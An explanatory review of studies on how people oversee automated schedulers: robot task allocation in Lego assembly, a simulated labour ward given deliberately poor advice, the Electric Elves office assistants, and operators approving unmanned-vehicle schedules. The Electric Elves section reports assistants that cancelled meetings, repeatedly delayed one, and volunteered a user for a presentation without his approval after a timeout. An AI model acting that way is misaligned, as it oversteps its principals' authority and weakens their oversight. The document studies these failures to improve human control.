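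| Assistant | Fetch B | Build D | 1 | 1 |
| Robot | Fetch E | Nothing | 0 | 1 |

The score is three, and a perfect score is zero. Naming the wrong task for someone counts twice, because the participant has named a task the person is not doing and missed the one they are doing. A blank answer would also score three here, which is the most a blank answer about current actions could score, since each team member does only one task at a time.

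### What participants knew about their team

| Average number of mistakes | Manual | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current actions | 1.00 | 0.67 | 2.13 |
| All completed tasks | 3.38 | 6.67 | 7.88 |

Participants made significantly more mistakes about current actions under the autonomous arrangement than under the semi-autonomous one. The manual group did not differ significantly from either. For mistakes about completed tasks, only the autonomous and manual groups differed significantly.

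An average of 2.13 mistakes is poor when a blank answer scores at most three. The teams in the 2014 experiment needed about nine minutes for 16 tasks. At that pace, a team would have finished five or six tasks after 200 seconds, so a blank answer about completed tasks would have scored about that many mistakes. Participants averaged 7.88, which suggests that they named tasks nobody had finished or credited tasks to the wrong person. They may have been recalling the schedule they had studied instead of the work they had seen.

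The groups were very small, and the published statistics imply between six and eight people in each. The averages for current actions are consistent with 17 mistakes among eight people in the autonomous group and four among six in the semi-autonomous group. The published value for this comparison is p < 0.014, but a two-sided test on the published averages and standard deviations gives about 0.03 with groups of that size, so the researchers probably used a one-sided test. A strict correction for three comparisons requires a p-value below 0.017, which the result for completed tasks (p < 0.0158) only just meets.

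Participants who had assigned all the tasks themselves were the most confident that they knew what the team was doing, but the semi-autonomous group made the fewest mistakes about current actions. The groups were small, so this pattern could be due to chance, but it suggests that making the plan can leave people feeling well informed whether or not they are. That confidence could make them less likely to check again.

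Of the five questions, the two most relevant to stepping in asked what would happen next and who could do the remaining work if the co-leader dropped out. Gombolay and colleagues report no significance test for the answers about future tasks and no scores for the question about a missing co-leader. The results therefore concern the present and the past, although a person replacing a schedule largely needs to know what is still to come.

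### Why the robot's schedule was harder to follow

One explanation from memory research is the generation effect, which is people's tendency to remember material better if they produced it themselves than if they only read it. A participant who has decided that the assistant should build kit D has already thought about the assistant, the kit and the alternatives.

The manual group also had more time with the plan, because they assigned the tasks before getting the same three minutes as everyone else to study the result. In the 2014 experiment, assigning all the tasks took about five minutes. If it took as long in 2017, the manual group spent about eight minutes on the plan and the autonomous group spent three. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of making decisions from the effect of extra time. A group that studied the robot's schedule for eight minutes would help to separate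 them.

The schedules may also have differed. In 2014, Gombolay and colleagues found signs that people who chose only their own tasks picked work that depended less on the rest of the team. If participants in 2017 did the same, the semi-autonomous group's schedules may have been easier to follow.

Participants in the autonomous group also had little reason to keep track of their colleagues. They learned from the messages when to start each task, and nobody had asked them to supervise the robot. They could give more attention to the Lego if they ignored what the others were doing. A foreman who knows he will have to reassign the work if a machine breaks down might watch the same team much more closely.

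### Awareness without an error to find

Unlike in the same group's hospital study, the researchers planted no error in the schedules, so the experiment did not measure how often people detect errors. It shows that people lost track of some of what the team was doing, but not that they would have missed a mistake.

How much this loss matters depends on the kind of error. If the robot had assigned itself to build kit F, which it cannot do, a participant could have caught the mistake during the three-minute review by comparing the schedule with what they knew about the robot. They would not have needed to remember the schedule 200 seconds into the work. The questionnaire measured what people knew during the work, without the schedule in front of them, but not how carefully they had read the schedule beforehand.

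The loss of awareness is more worrying if the schedule is sound but the assistant fetches the wrong kit, because a participant who doesn't know the assistant's task has nothing to compare his actions with. But a real factory could leave the schedule on a screen, and a worker who glances at it when something looks odd may catch the mistake despite a poor score on a memory test.

Remembering every assignment would not be enough to catch an error like the missing certificate in the nurses' rota, because a person needs information from outside the plan to detect it.

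### When people should keep the authority

The 2017 article qualifies the earlier advice to give robots as much autonomy as possible. Gombolay and colleagues recommend that people keep the main authority over the schedule if they are likely to have to adjust the assignments, or if poorer human performance caused by lower awareness would have serious consequences. The robot can have the main authority if intervention is unlikely or the consequences of poorer human performance would be minor. They consider a mixed-initiative approach a suitable middle ground in many applications.

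These two conditions overlap when people rarely need to intervene but a bad intervention would be very damaging. The first half of the rule then gives authority to the person, and the second half gives it to the robot. This case is important because employers are most willing to trust software that usually works well. The route between two thunderstorms is another example.

Multiplying the probability by the cost removes the contradiction. Counting only time, letting the robot assign the tasks pays off when

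probability of having to intervene × extra time lost through lower awareness < time the robot saves

The robot in the 2014 experiment saved 347 seconds per job compared with manual scheduling. If someone has to intervene in one job out of 20, lower awareness would have to add almost two hours to each intervention to cancel that saving. This is implausible for a Lego kit, but more plausible in a factory where one wrong part can stop the line. If a mistake could injure someone, time is the wrong measure.

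The researchers measured neither number on the left side. They never made participants take over from the robot, so nobody knows how much time, if any, participants would have lost because of their lower awareness. The probability is also hard to estimate in advance, especially for brittle software.

The rule also assumes that making the plan keeps people ready to fix it. The 2017 results give this some support, but people who make a schedule can also become attached to its mistakes. In the earlier experiment, some participants assigned themselves too much work, and the researchers did not test whether they noticed.

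The evidence for semi-autonomous control is limited. The semi-autonomous group made few mistakes about current actions, but its average number of mistakes about completed tasks was closer to the autonomous group's. The group also had only about six people, and their scores on that question varied widely. The drawbacks are clearer in the 2014 results, where sharing the decisions added about two minutes to the job compared with leaving them all to the robot, and participants liked it less.

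### Does more automation make failures worse?

The assembly results fit a broader claim called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The more work people hand over to automation, the better things go while it works, and the worse they go when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues base the claim on a meta-analysis that Linda Onnasch and colleagues published in 2014. DOA stands for degree of automation, which rises when a machine does more of one stage of the work or takes over a later stage. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

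The meta-analysis covers 18 experiments from fields such as aviation and process control. Few reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment twice, once by degree of automation and once by results. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around zero when they are unrelated.

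| As the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after taking over from failed automation | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All three averages differ significantly from zero, but the results varied between experiments. Awareness fell in five of the 11, stayed the same in four and rose in two.

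The trade-off seemed sharpest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, as a robot does when it assigns tasks. Across the experiments that included both kinds of automation, the average tau for performance after a failure was −0.90. However, only two of these experiments appear to have measured such performance, and members of the meta-analysis team ran both.

The situation awareness category includes direct measures, such as the questionnaire technique that Gombolay and colleagues used, but it also counts people as less aware if they followed wrong advice or overlooked a problem that the automation had not flagged. Its average of −0.29 therefore combines knowing what is going on with catching mistakes, and does not show the effect on error detection alone. In the experiments in the second row, the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task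 by hand, so they did not have to discover that a plausible plan was wrong.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) raise the sharpest objection in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They consider the evidence weak for complex work, so they tested the claim with expert operators performing realistic control tasks in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. They did not find the predicted trade-off.

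In a separate exchange with the human factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning question more broadly whether data from experiments can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They share the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that simple and complex technological systems differ in kind, not just in degree. If so, a Lego assembly task is not a small version of a factory, and researchers would do better to derive design principles by studying complex work itself.

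This objection has some force because the participants were students in 14 of the meta-analysis's 18 experiments, and only three experiments used experts. The meta-analysis found no sign that expertise changed the trade-off, but three experiments are too few to rule out an effect.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the simulator study did not properly test the lumberjack effect. They argue that its simulation, measures and results limit what Jamieson and Skraaning can conclude. A fair test is hard to arrange. The versions of the automation have to differ in how much they take over, and the automation has to fail in a way that forces people to work without it. The study also needs enough operators to distinguish a small effect from none, and professional operators are scarce. Finding no difference does not prove that there is none, especially with few participants.

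The two sides may both be right about the people they studied. Experienced operators know their plant from years of work and may understand what is happening without making a particular decision themselves. A student who has just learned the rules of a Lego task knows little about the job beyond the schedule. If so, the loss of awareness in the assembly experiment would shrink as workers gained experience, although nobody has tested this with the robot. Gombolay and colleagues acknowledge that their young students differ from the older, working adults such robots would join, and recommend repeating the experiments in several factories.

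## Hospital staff given good and bad scheduling advice

In *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care*, Gombolay, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 24 nurses and physicians run a simulated labour ward while a robot or a computer made suggestions. Unlike the students in the same group's Lego experiment, these participants knew the work, and some of the advice was deliberately poor.

### The resource nurse's job

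The resource nurse on a labour ward assigns each patient a nurse and a room. She also assigns technicians to operations, calls in extra staff, and can delay or cancel a planned caesarean if the ward is too busy. A nurse can usually look after two women in labour, but only one if that woman is pushing or in the operating theatre. Many patients arrive unannounced and nobody knows how long a labour will last, so the plan keeps changing. The resource nurse tracks it on a handwritten whiteboard.

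The simulation copied the labour ward at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In *Association Between Labor and Delivery Unit Census and Delays in Patient Management* (Molina, Gombolay and colleagues, 2018), 13 of the hospital's 18 resource nurses tried it. They had a median of 13.5 years in the role, and all said it reflected their real work at least somewhat well. Decisions slowed as the ward filled up. For each additional patient in the waiting room, a woman who needed a caesarean reached the operating theatre about 14 simulated minutes later.

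### A program that learned from nurses' choices

With about ten nurses, 20 rooms and 20 patients, there are far too many possible plans for a computer to search them all. The researchers also had no formula for what makes a plan good, because experts can usually say what they consider but not how they weigh it, so they had the program learn from examples. Seven resource nurses, none of whom took part in the later experiment, ran the simulated ward for two and a half hours and made just over 3,000 decisions.

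For each decision, the program compared what the nurse did with everything else she could have done at that moment. Suppose she gives a new patient to a nurse who has none, although another nurse with one patient is also available. The program records how the two options differ and which one she chose. From many such pairs it builds a decision tree, a branching series of questions that predicts which of two options a resource nurse would prefer. To give advice, it compares every option with every other:

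score of an option = number of other options that the program predicts a nurse would rank below it

The program recommends the option with the highest score. Its data cover the type of patient, the type of room, whether the room is occupied, and how many patients each nurse has and in what role. They do not include each nurse's experience.

### How the researchers made poor advice

To produce poor advice, the researchers had the program recommend the option with the lowest score. The result was often impossible, such as moving a patient into an occupied room. Gombolay (2017) explains in his doctoral thesis, *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling*, that impossible advice alone might be trivially easy to spot. The researchers therefore added a second method, in which the program removed every option that broke a rule and recommended the worst of the rest, such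 as sending a patient to triage, where staff assess new arrivals, just after an operation. The program chose between the two methods at random.

The participants, 23 women and one man, played the resource nurse in four ten-minute sessions, each representing four hours on the ward. In two sessions, a small humanoid robot called Nao spoke the advice and gestured. In the other two, the same synthetic voice came from the computer. The advice also appeared as text on the screen in every session. Once the voice had finished, the participant clicked a button to accept or reject the advice, but could not edit it.

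The advice within a session was either all good or all bad, and nobody told the participants which. Some participants had two sessions of good advice followed by two of bad advice, and the others had the bad advice first.

### What the staff accepted and rejected

| | Robot | Computer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor advice rejected | 178 of 204 (87.3%) | 193 of 214 (90.2%) | 371 of 418 (88.8%) |
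| Poor advice accepted | 26 (12.7%) | 21 (9.8%) | 47 (11.2%) |
| Sound advice accepted | 188 of 208 (90.4%) | 176 of 203 (86.7%) | 364 of 411 (88.6%) |
| Sound advice rejected | 20 (9.6%) | 27 (13.3%) | 47 (11.4%) |

If every rejection of poor advice counts as noticing an error, the detection rate was 89%. That is much higher than the 60% suggested by the results from the ten pilots who saw a poor route between thunderstorms.

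The abstract of Gombolay's thesis gives a different figure: nurses and physicians "agreed with the algorithm's advice 90% of the time". This figure covers only the sound advice given to the first 17 participants, who accepted 264 of 294 sound suggestions. They accepted 299 of all 585 suggestions, or 51%, which was appropriate because half the advice was poor. The 90% therefore describes how well the program imitates a resource nurse. The same 17 people detected 256 of 291 poor suggestions, or 88%.

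Gombolay and colleagues acknowledge that people may accept advice that is not good. They had obstetricians and other labour ward professionals review what the program had learned, but the experiment labelled advice "sound" if the program ranked it first and "poor" if the program ranked it last. One of their examples of poor advice is giving a new patient to a nurse who already has patients, but this can be reasonable, since nurses often care for two. Some of the 47 poor suggestions that participants accepted may therefore have been harmless, and some of the 47 sound ones they rejected may have been wrong.

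### The robot and the computer as advisers

The researchers worried that people would trust a robot too much. They cite an experiment by Robinette and colleagues (2016) in which every participant in a mock building fire followed a robot guide, even when it led them along unsafe routes.

The hospital staff accepted both bad and good advice slightly more often from the robot than from the computer, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.34 for bad advice and p = 0.24 for good advice). Their sensitivity, a measure of how well they told bad advice from good, was about 2.4 with both.

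The result rules out a large effect of the robot but not a modest one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in how often people accepted poor advice runs from three percentage points lower with the robot to nine points higher. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes that 829 answers from 24 people are independent.

Participants liked the robot better than the computer. They were more inclined to see it as a possible friend and a social being, and the computer did not score significantly better on any of the 37 questions. But they trusted the two about equally, rating both 4.2 out of seven on average. Trust depended much more on the quality of the advice, averaging 5.2 after sound advice and 3.2 after poor advice.

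### When the quality of the advice changed

Gombolay and colleagues argue that the robot helped people adjust when the advice changed between the second and third sessions. They compare participants who had received only poor advice so far with participants who had just switched to poor advice after two sessions of sound advice. With the computer, the first group accepted 4 of 60 poor suggestions (7%) and the second accepted 9 of 51 (18%). With the robot, the first group accepted 5 of 52 (10%) and the second accepted 7 of 49 (14%).

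The evidence for this advantage is weak. The published p-value for the computer, 0.036, is one-sided, and a two-sided test gives 0.07. When the advice changed from poor to sound, the rejection of sound advice rose more with the robot (from 4% to 13%) than with the computer (from 12% to 18%). In another test in the article, both kinds of mistake were most common with the computer after a change (p = 0.002). But after the switch to poor advice, the number of suggestions accepted differed by only two between the advisers, out of about 50 each.

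A clearer pattern appears when the results for the robot and the computer are combined:

| Session | Poor advice accepted | Sound advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First | 14 of 99 (14%) | 15 of 97 (15%) |
| Second, same quality as the first | 9 of 112 (8%) | 9 of 108 (8%) |
| Third, after the change | 16 of 100 (16%) | 16 of 106 (15%) |
| Fourth, same quality as the third | 8 of 107 (7%) | 7 of 100 (7%) |

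Both mistakes became about half as common in the second session, returned to their original level in the third, when the advice changed, and then halved again. Practice with the simulation can't explain the rise. Participants probably worked out whether the current advice was generally good or bad and judged later suggestions partly on that basis.

Gombolay kept the quality of the advice constant within each session, expecting that people would need time to recognise it and settle into a response. The 89% is therefore hard to apply to a real ward, where an occasional bad suggestion would come among many good ones. A participant who has decided that the adviser is useless can reject every suggestion without examining it.

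### Why the staff caught most of the poor advice

Not all of the participants were resource nurses, but Gombolay notes that they work alongside one and understand how she makes decisions. A person with no hospital experience might not know why a patient should not go to triage after an operation. The experiment included no novices, so it can't show how much this knowledge helped. Expertise alone is not enough, because the pilots who accepted the poor route were also experienced.

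Participants also judged one assignment at a time, and a new suggestion came a little less than once a minute. They were already running the ward, so they had reason to know which rooms were free and which nurses were busy. They answered about two seconds after the voice stopped, and took only slightly longer when the advice was poor. Someone reviewing a complete rota would have to find a bad assignment among dozens of others and work out how the assignments affect one another.

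The main reason was probably the nature of the errors, since anyone who looks at the board can see that a room is occupied. Gombolay and colleagues do not report separate results for impossible advice and advice that was merely bad. If half the poor suggestions were impossible and participants rejected all of those, they accepted about 22% of the rest, a detection rate of about 78% for advice that was possible but bad.

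Even the suggestions that followed the rules were unusually bad, because they were the worst the program could find. A scheduling program that works as intended recommends the option it ranks first, and its mistakes come from incomplete data or an incomplete model of the work. For example, it might give a difficult patient to the nurse with the fewest patients, without accounting for the fact that the nurse is new to the ward. This experiment would have counted that suggestion as good advice and recorded a participant who rejected it as making a mistake.

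### Rare errors and long use

Each participant saw about 17 poor suggestions in 40 minutes. Staff on a real ward would see errors much less often, because a hospital would not keep software that was wrong half the time.

As with the nurses' rota, a sensible checker objects less readily when errors are rare. If half the suggestions are poor, a checker with a sensitivity of 2.4 who considers missing an error and rejecting a sound suggestion equally bad should catch about 88% of the errors, close to what the participants achieved. If only 4% are poor, the same checker would catch only about 45%, or more if she considers missing an error worse. The calculation leaves out complacency, which could reduce the rate further.

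The experiment was too small and too short to measure directly how well people detect rare errors after long periods of good advice. If one suggestion in 100 had been poor, the 24 participants would have seen about eight poor suggestions in total, too few for a reliable detection rate. Participants received good advice for at most two sessions, or 20 minutes, before it turned bad. Months of good advice might make people much less alert, or teach them which kinds of suggestion to doubt. Gombolay and colleagues leave a study lasting days and weeks to future work.

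The robot also spent three hours on the real ward, where three people asked it ten questions. Three of the exchanges failed because of background noise. The robot had to read the whiteboard to know the state of the ward. Its software had misread about one handwritten name in six in earlier tests, so a person checked its readings during the trial. A misread name that got past this check could lead to advice that fit the software's data but not the actual ward. That could not happen in the simulation, which always gave the software correct information.

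The resource nurse would also have to check the advice while doing the rest of her job. Molina and colleagues found that her decisions already take longer when the ward is full, which is when she would have the most reason to accept a suggestion without looking at the board. Gombolay and colleagues do not report whether participants missed more errors when the simulated ward was busy.

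## Office assistants that rescheduled meetings on their own

The hospital staff answered every suggestion before anything changed on the simulated ward. In an office, the person responsible for a decision is often in a car or another meeting when it is needed. Electric Elves, a project at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, gave researchers software assistants that could make such decisions without them.

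*Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes assistants, each named Friday, that worked for one person apiece. Each assistant tracked its user through their calendar, computer activity, infrared signals inside the building and a GPS device outside. If the user seemed unlikely to reach a meeting on time, the assistant asked whether to cancel the meeting, delay it or let it start without them, then passed the answer on to the other participants. If the user didn't answer, the assistant had to decide on its own. The assistants also ran auctions to choose speakers for research meetings, and ordered lunch.

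A decision about a meeting was wrong mainly if it didn't fit the user's plans, so users needed no special skill to recognise a mistake, unlike the pilots who had to judge a route between two thunderstorms. The difficulty was reaching users before the decision took effect.

The researchers designed the project to study coordination among software agents, according to *Electric Elves* (2008), a retrospective by Tambe, Bowring and colleagues. They had not anticipated several of the issues it raised, including adjustable autonomy, the passing of decisions between person and system.

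### Learning when to act alone

*Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000) describes the first version of the assistant, which learned from its user. When there was a problem with a meeting, a dialogue box gave the reason and listed the options, such as a five-minute delay. The user could also tick a box to say whether the assistant should ask for confirmation in similar situations. A learning program called C4.5 used the answers to build two decision trees. One predicted which option the user would choose, and the other whether the user would want to be asked.

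Five people tried this version for two weeks, and the researchers published results for two of them. One user's assistant stopped making errors after its first ten meetings, and this user let it make every decision. The other user's assistant continued to make errors, apparently because the user chose a different option each time, and was never allowed to decide on its own.

Both users seem to have matched their trust to the assistant's record, but the records were short. The first user's record covered 20 meetings, so the run without errors lasted about ten meetings. An assistant that is wrong one time in five would have a run that long about 11% of the time. A user who hands over every decision also stops answering the questions that would expose later errors.

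### Four mistakes

According to *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002), the next problem was that an assistant that had learned to leave a decision to its user waited indefinitely for an answer, while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The researchers therefore had the assistant act on its own prediction if the user did not answer within five minutes.

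They then ran the system around the clock, and it made some serious mistakes:

- Milind Tambe's assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples.
- David Pynadath's assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- One assistant delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was correctly applying a rule it had learned, but the rule ignored the nuisance to everyone else.
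- Tambe's assistant volunteered him for a presentation he was unwilling to give. It had again generalised from too few examples, and acted when the time limit expired.

The assistants had learned to ask in situations where their users did not want them to decide alone. But if a user did not respond within five minutes, the assistant made the decision itself, even if the user had never seen the question. In effect, a decision that needed the user's approval became one that went ahead unless the user objected in time.

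Scerri and colleagues do not say how users discovered these mistakes or how long it took them. The assistants announced changes to all the participants, so people probably learned of a cancellation after it had taken effect. The mistakes were also hard to overlook, since anyone invited to a repeatedly delayed meeting would notice the problem long before the fiftieth delay.

A single unnecessary delay is much harder to recognise. Participants who hear that a meeting will start 15 minutes late can't tell that their missing colleague would have arrived in two minutes. The colleague also receives the message and may slow down, arriving just in time for the new start and making the delay appear necessary.

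### Who decides, and for how long

The researchers replaced the learned rules with "transfer-of-control strategies", sequences that specify who may decide, for how long, and what happens if no decision comes. A strategy can also include actions that allow more time for a decision, such as briefly delaying the meeting.

Each strategy is a string of letters, where H stands for the human user, A for the assistant and D for a move that buys time. When the original assistants left a decision to the user, they waited as long as it took, which is strategy H. The five-minute limit turned this into H(5)A. In HDA, the assistant asks the user, delays the meeting if there is no answer, and decides alone if there is still none.

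To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculate their expected utility, which is the average value of the outcome after subtracting the costs. For a strategy that asks the user first and lets the assistant take over at time T, the formula is

EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) × [Q(user) − W(t)] dt + [1 − P(T)] × [Q(assistant) − W(T)]

Q is the expected value of a decision, which depends on how likely it is to be right and how bad a mistake would be. W(t) is the total burden of keeping other people waiting until time t. The function p(t) gives how likely the user is to answer at each moment, and P(T) is the chance that they have answered by time T.

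The integral covers every case in which the user answers in time, and subtracts a penalty for the wait. The rest of the formula covers the cases in which the user does not answer and the assistant decides.

The best moment to take over is where the slope of EU(T) is zero. If the user is equally likely to answer in any minute, and the quality of the decisions does not change over time, this gives a simple rule. The assistant should take over when

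rate of answering × [Q(user) − Q(assistant)] = rate at which the cost of waiting is rising

The left side is what a little more waiting can be expected to gain, and the right side is what it costs.

### How long to wait for an answer

Suppose a user's decision is worth 4 points more than the assistant's, and the user answers at a rate of 0.2 per minute, or after five minutes on average. After t minutes of waiting, the cost is rising by 0.1 × t points per minute, because colleagues mind the tenth minute more than the first. (The points are invented.) The assistant should stop waiting when

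0.2 × 4 = 0.1 × t

which happens at eight minutes. By then the user has answered in 80% of cases. On average, this strategy is worth 2.0 points more than letting the assistant decide at once. Waiting indefinitely is worth only 1.5 points more.

A fixed limit of five minutes would be worth 1.9 points more, so it is nearly as good in this case. It does much worse when circumstances change. Scerri and colleagues estimated that users took five minutes on average to answer at their workstations, but an hour on a handheld computer. With the same cost of waiting, the rule gives very different limits:

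| Where the user is | Advantage of the user's decision | Assistant takes over after | Chance of an answer by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a workstation | 4 points | 8 minutes | 80% |
| At a workstation | 40 points | 80 minutes | Almost 100% |
| Away, with a handheld | 4 points | 40 seconds | 1% |
| Away, with a handheld | 40 points | 6 minutes 40 seconds | 11% |

When the user is away and the decision is important, the assistant still decides alone in almost nine cases out of ten. This follows from the formula because an answer is unlikely to come soon and the disruption to the people in the meeting room keeps growing. The result is still unattractive because a mistake in this case is ten times as harmful.

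Whether the assistant should take over also depends on how the harm from waiting grows. Suppose each minute of waiting lost the same 0.1 points. For the user at a workstation, the expected gain from waiting is at least 0.8 points per minute, always more than the loss, so an assistant that had asked should never take over. For the user with a handheld and an advantage of 4 points, the expected gain is only about 0.07 points per minute, so the assistant should decide at once. Scerri and colleagues derive the general result that, when the rate of answering is constant, the case for taking a decision back from a person depends on waiting becoming more harmful as it goes on.

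### Buying time with a reversible step

A short delay to the meeting can help when the assistant would otherwise have to choose between a poor decision now and a good one too late. Suppose that after eight minutes without an answer, the assistant announces a delay that returns the penalty for waiting to its starting rate. The assistant is then in the same position as when it first asked, so waiting another eight minutes is again worth 2.0 points more than deciding alone. The delay is worthwhile if the other participants lose less than that. The extra eight minutes raise the share of cases in which the user has answered from 80% to 96%.

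If every delay carried the same penalty, this calculation would justify another delay eight minutes later, and another after that, until the meeting had again moved 50 times. The researchers therefore made the penalty for a new delay depend on earlier ones, which effectively ruled out a fourth.

Delays are most useful when the user is fairly likely to answer, but not immediately. A delay inconveniences everyone for nothing if the user has no chance of seeing the message, and it saves little waiting if the user is about to answer anyway.

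A mistaken delay also does less damage than a mistaken cancellation, because the meeting still takes place. As future work, Scerri and colleagues propose letting an assistant make decisions that its user can reverse. This would move the user's check from before the decision to after it, so it works only if the user hears about the decision while it is still easy to undo. A user who sees a 15-minute delay immediately can withdraw it, but ten minutes later the other participants may have started something else.

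The real assistants chose their strategies with a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability of each outcome. For each meeting, the model had 2,800 states, which combined details such as the time, the user's location and any earlier delays. The software calculated the best action for every state in advance, so an assistant could adjust as soon as its user moved or answered.

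In an example from Chalupsky and colleagues, the assistant asks an absent user what to do five minutes before a meeting. It keeps waiting when the meeting is due to start. If the user is still missing five minutes after the scheduled start, it delays the meeting by 15 minutes without permission.

Users who did not want to leave every decision to a calculation could set fixed rules. Some banned their assistants from moving meetings to lunchtime or from acting without asking in certain situations. The software followed these bans even when breaking one would have increased expected utility. A ban therefore protected users even when the assistant's estimates were wrong, but only in situations they had thought of beforehand.

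### Seven months in the office

About ten people in one research group used the assistants between June and December 2000. The assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings, fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled. The assistants usually made at least half of these changes on their own, without an answer from the user. If these shares held for the whole group, the assistants changed about 175 meetings or more on their own.

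Scerri and colleagues report that the new version never repeated the serious mistakes of the first. Its mistakes were typically small, such as consulting the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. Group members sent very few emails to announce delays, and most felt comfortable with their assistants.

The assistants also chose the speaker in five of the seven auctions the researchers list. A person chose in the other two because of special circumstances, such as a first-time visitor. These auctions were so alike that the researchers could replace the whole decision model with three lines of code that asked the human team leader first and then let the software decide.

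These results are good evidence that the new version was better than the old one, but they do not show how often it was wrong. Nobody appears to have asked users which of the assistants' autonomous changes they would have made themselves, so the error rate and the share of errors that users noticed are both unknown. The researchers acknowledge that user feedback is too subjective to determine whether the decisions were the best possible.

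The researchers also compared the assistants' strategies with those their formula predicted and found a close match. This confirms that the software worked as intended, but it does not test whether the assumed values and probabilities were right, because both calculations rely on similar assumptions.

The users were also unusual because some of them, including Tambe and Pynadath, had built the system and would have known what to suspect when a meeting moved. Office workers who didn't know how the system worked might have assumed a colleague had asked for the delay.

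Some users adapted to the software by arriving a minute or two early, in case their assistants decided they were late and delayed the meeting. This avoided the error without correcting it, so the problem would not appear in a count of rejected decisions.

### Decisions that the user never sees

The formula requires an estimate of how much better the user's decision would be than the assistant's. Small errors in this estimate do little harm. In the workstation example, an assistant that estimates the user's advantage at 3 points when it is 4 takes over after six minutes and loses only 0.05 points on average.

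Larger errors in the assistant's estimate do more harm. If it estimates the user's advantage at 1 point, it takes over after two minutes and makes 67% of the decisions alone instead of 20%. This loses 0.8 points per decision. If it wrongly concludes that it is as good as the user, it never asks, and the entire benefit of 2.0 points is lost. In both cases, the user makes fewer of the decisions and has no easy way to tell that a wrong estimate is the reason.

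Scerri and colleagues tested their system's sensitivity by varying the weights in its calculations and counting the states in which it would ask its user. Small changes made little difference near the original values, but sometimes altered the assistant's behaviour sharply at other values. The stability near the original values may therefore not carry over to another office.

In the same tests, as the penalty for changing a meeting rose, the number of states in which the assistant consulted the user increased and then fell. When the penalty was low, the assistant could act alone because mistakes did little harm. When it was very high, the assistant could confidently leave the meeting where it was, so a high penalty does not guarantee that the user gets a say.

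An assistant can sometimes check its reliability without asking its user. If it tells the other attendees that its user will attend, it can soon check whether the user arrived. But if it delays the meeting, it changes the behaviour it was trying to predict, because a user who hears of the delay has no reason to hurry. Sensors also can't detect whether Tambe is willing to give a presentation.

One remedy, which Scerri and colleagues did not try, would be to show users a random sample of the decisions that the assistant made alone. The formula counts the harm of keeping colleagues waiting for an answer, but nobody is waiting when the question comes the next day. Reviewing one in ten of about 175 changes would have meant fewer than 20 questions for the whole group in seven months. That is enough to show whether an assistant is often wrong, though not to measure a rare error precisely.

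Asking the user does not guarantee that the error is caught either. In the model, a user's answer is always correct. This is a fairly reasonable assumption for a question such as "Will you be there in 15 minutes?", although people are often too optimistic about when they will arrive. It would be a poor assumption for the pilots who accepted the route between two thunderstorms. If people sometimes approve bad plans, the formula overestimates the value of asking them, and a better estimate would include how often they catch errors.

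The formula also treats each decision in isolation. Scerri and colleagues point out that a user given many decisions at once is less likely to answer any of them promptly, which is also a concern with permission requests from today's AI agents. In the example, a slower answer makes the assistant take over sooner, so busier users would have less say. This matters even more when many unmanned aircraft have only a few people to answer their requests, a setting to which Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004) later applied transfer-of-control strategies in *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*.

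## Operators who approve schedules for several unmanned vehicles

A single unmanned vehicle often needs several operators. The military Predator drone, for example, has a crew of three. The US Department of Defense would like one person to supervise several vehicles at once. That person couldn't steer each vehicle, so a computer would draw up the schedule and the person would approve it.

Mary Cummings and Andrew Clare studied operators who approve schedules for several simulated unmanned vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues write that planning software finds routes and allocates resources faster than people do, but is brittle. They kept a person involved because an operator's knowledge and experience can help when something unforeseen happens.

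### One operator and four vehicles

Clare, Cummings and colleagues describe the simulation in most detail in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*. The operator supervised two unarmed aircraft, an armed aircraft and a boat. These vehicles searched land and sea for ten hidden targets, followed the ones they found and destroyed the hostile ones. Only the operator could decide whether a target was hostile and approve a weapon launch.

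The operator approved a list of tasks, such as searching an area or following a target, but the software controlled which vehicle did each one. The vehicles divided the tasks by auction. Each vehicle bid for the tasks that would most improve its own plan, and the highest bidder got the task. The vehicles could later swap tasks without the operator's approval, and the operator could never give an order to a single vehicle.

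When the software found a schedule that it rated at least 5% better than the current one, a button flashed green and a sound played. Pressing the button opened a screen that compared how much of the map the current and proposed schedules would search and what share of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks each would cover. The operator could accept the proposal, reject it, or drag an omitted task into a working copy to see whether the software could fit it in. If the operator did nothing, the vehicles kept to the last approved schedule.

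The screen did not show why the software had left a task out. One participant complained that tasks went unassigned while vehicles seemed idle, and another said they "had to trick it into doing things". Both may have been wrong about the schedules. Clare and colleagues had taught them little about how the software worked, and suspect that they did not know all the constraints it took into account.

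The researchers planted no errors in the proposed schedules and judged each mission by its results, such as the share of targets found and how long the vehicles tracked them. The share of errors that operators caught therefore can't be calculated.

### Following the prompts or ignoring them

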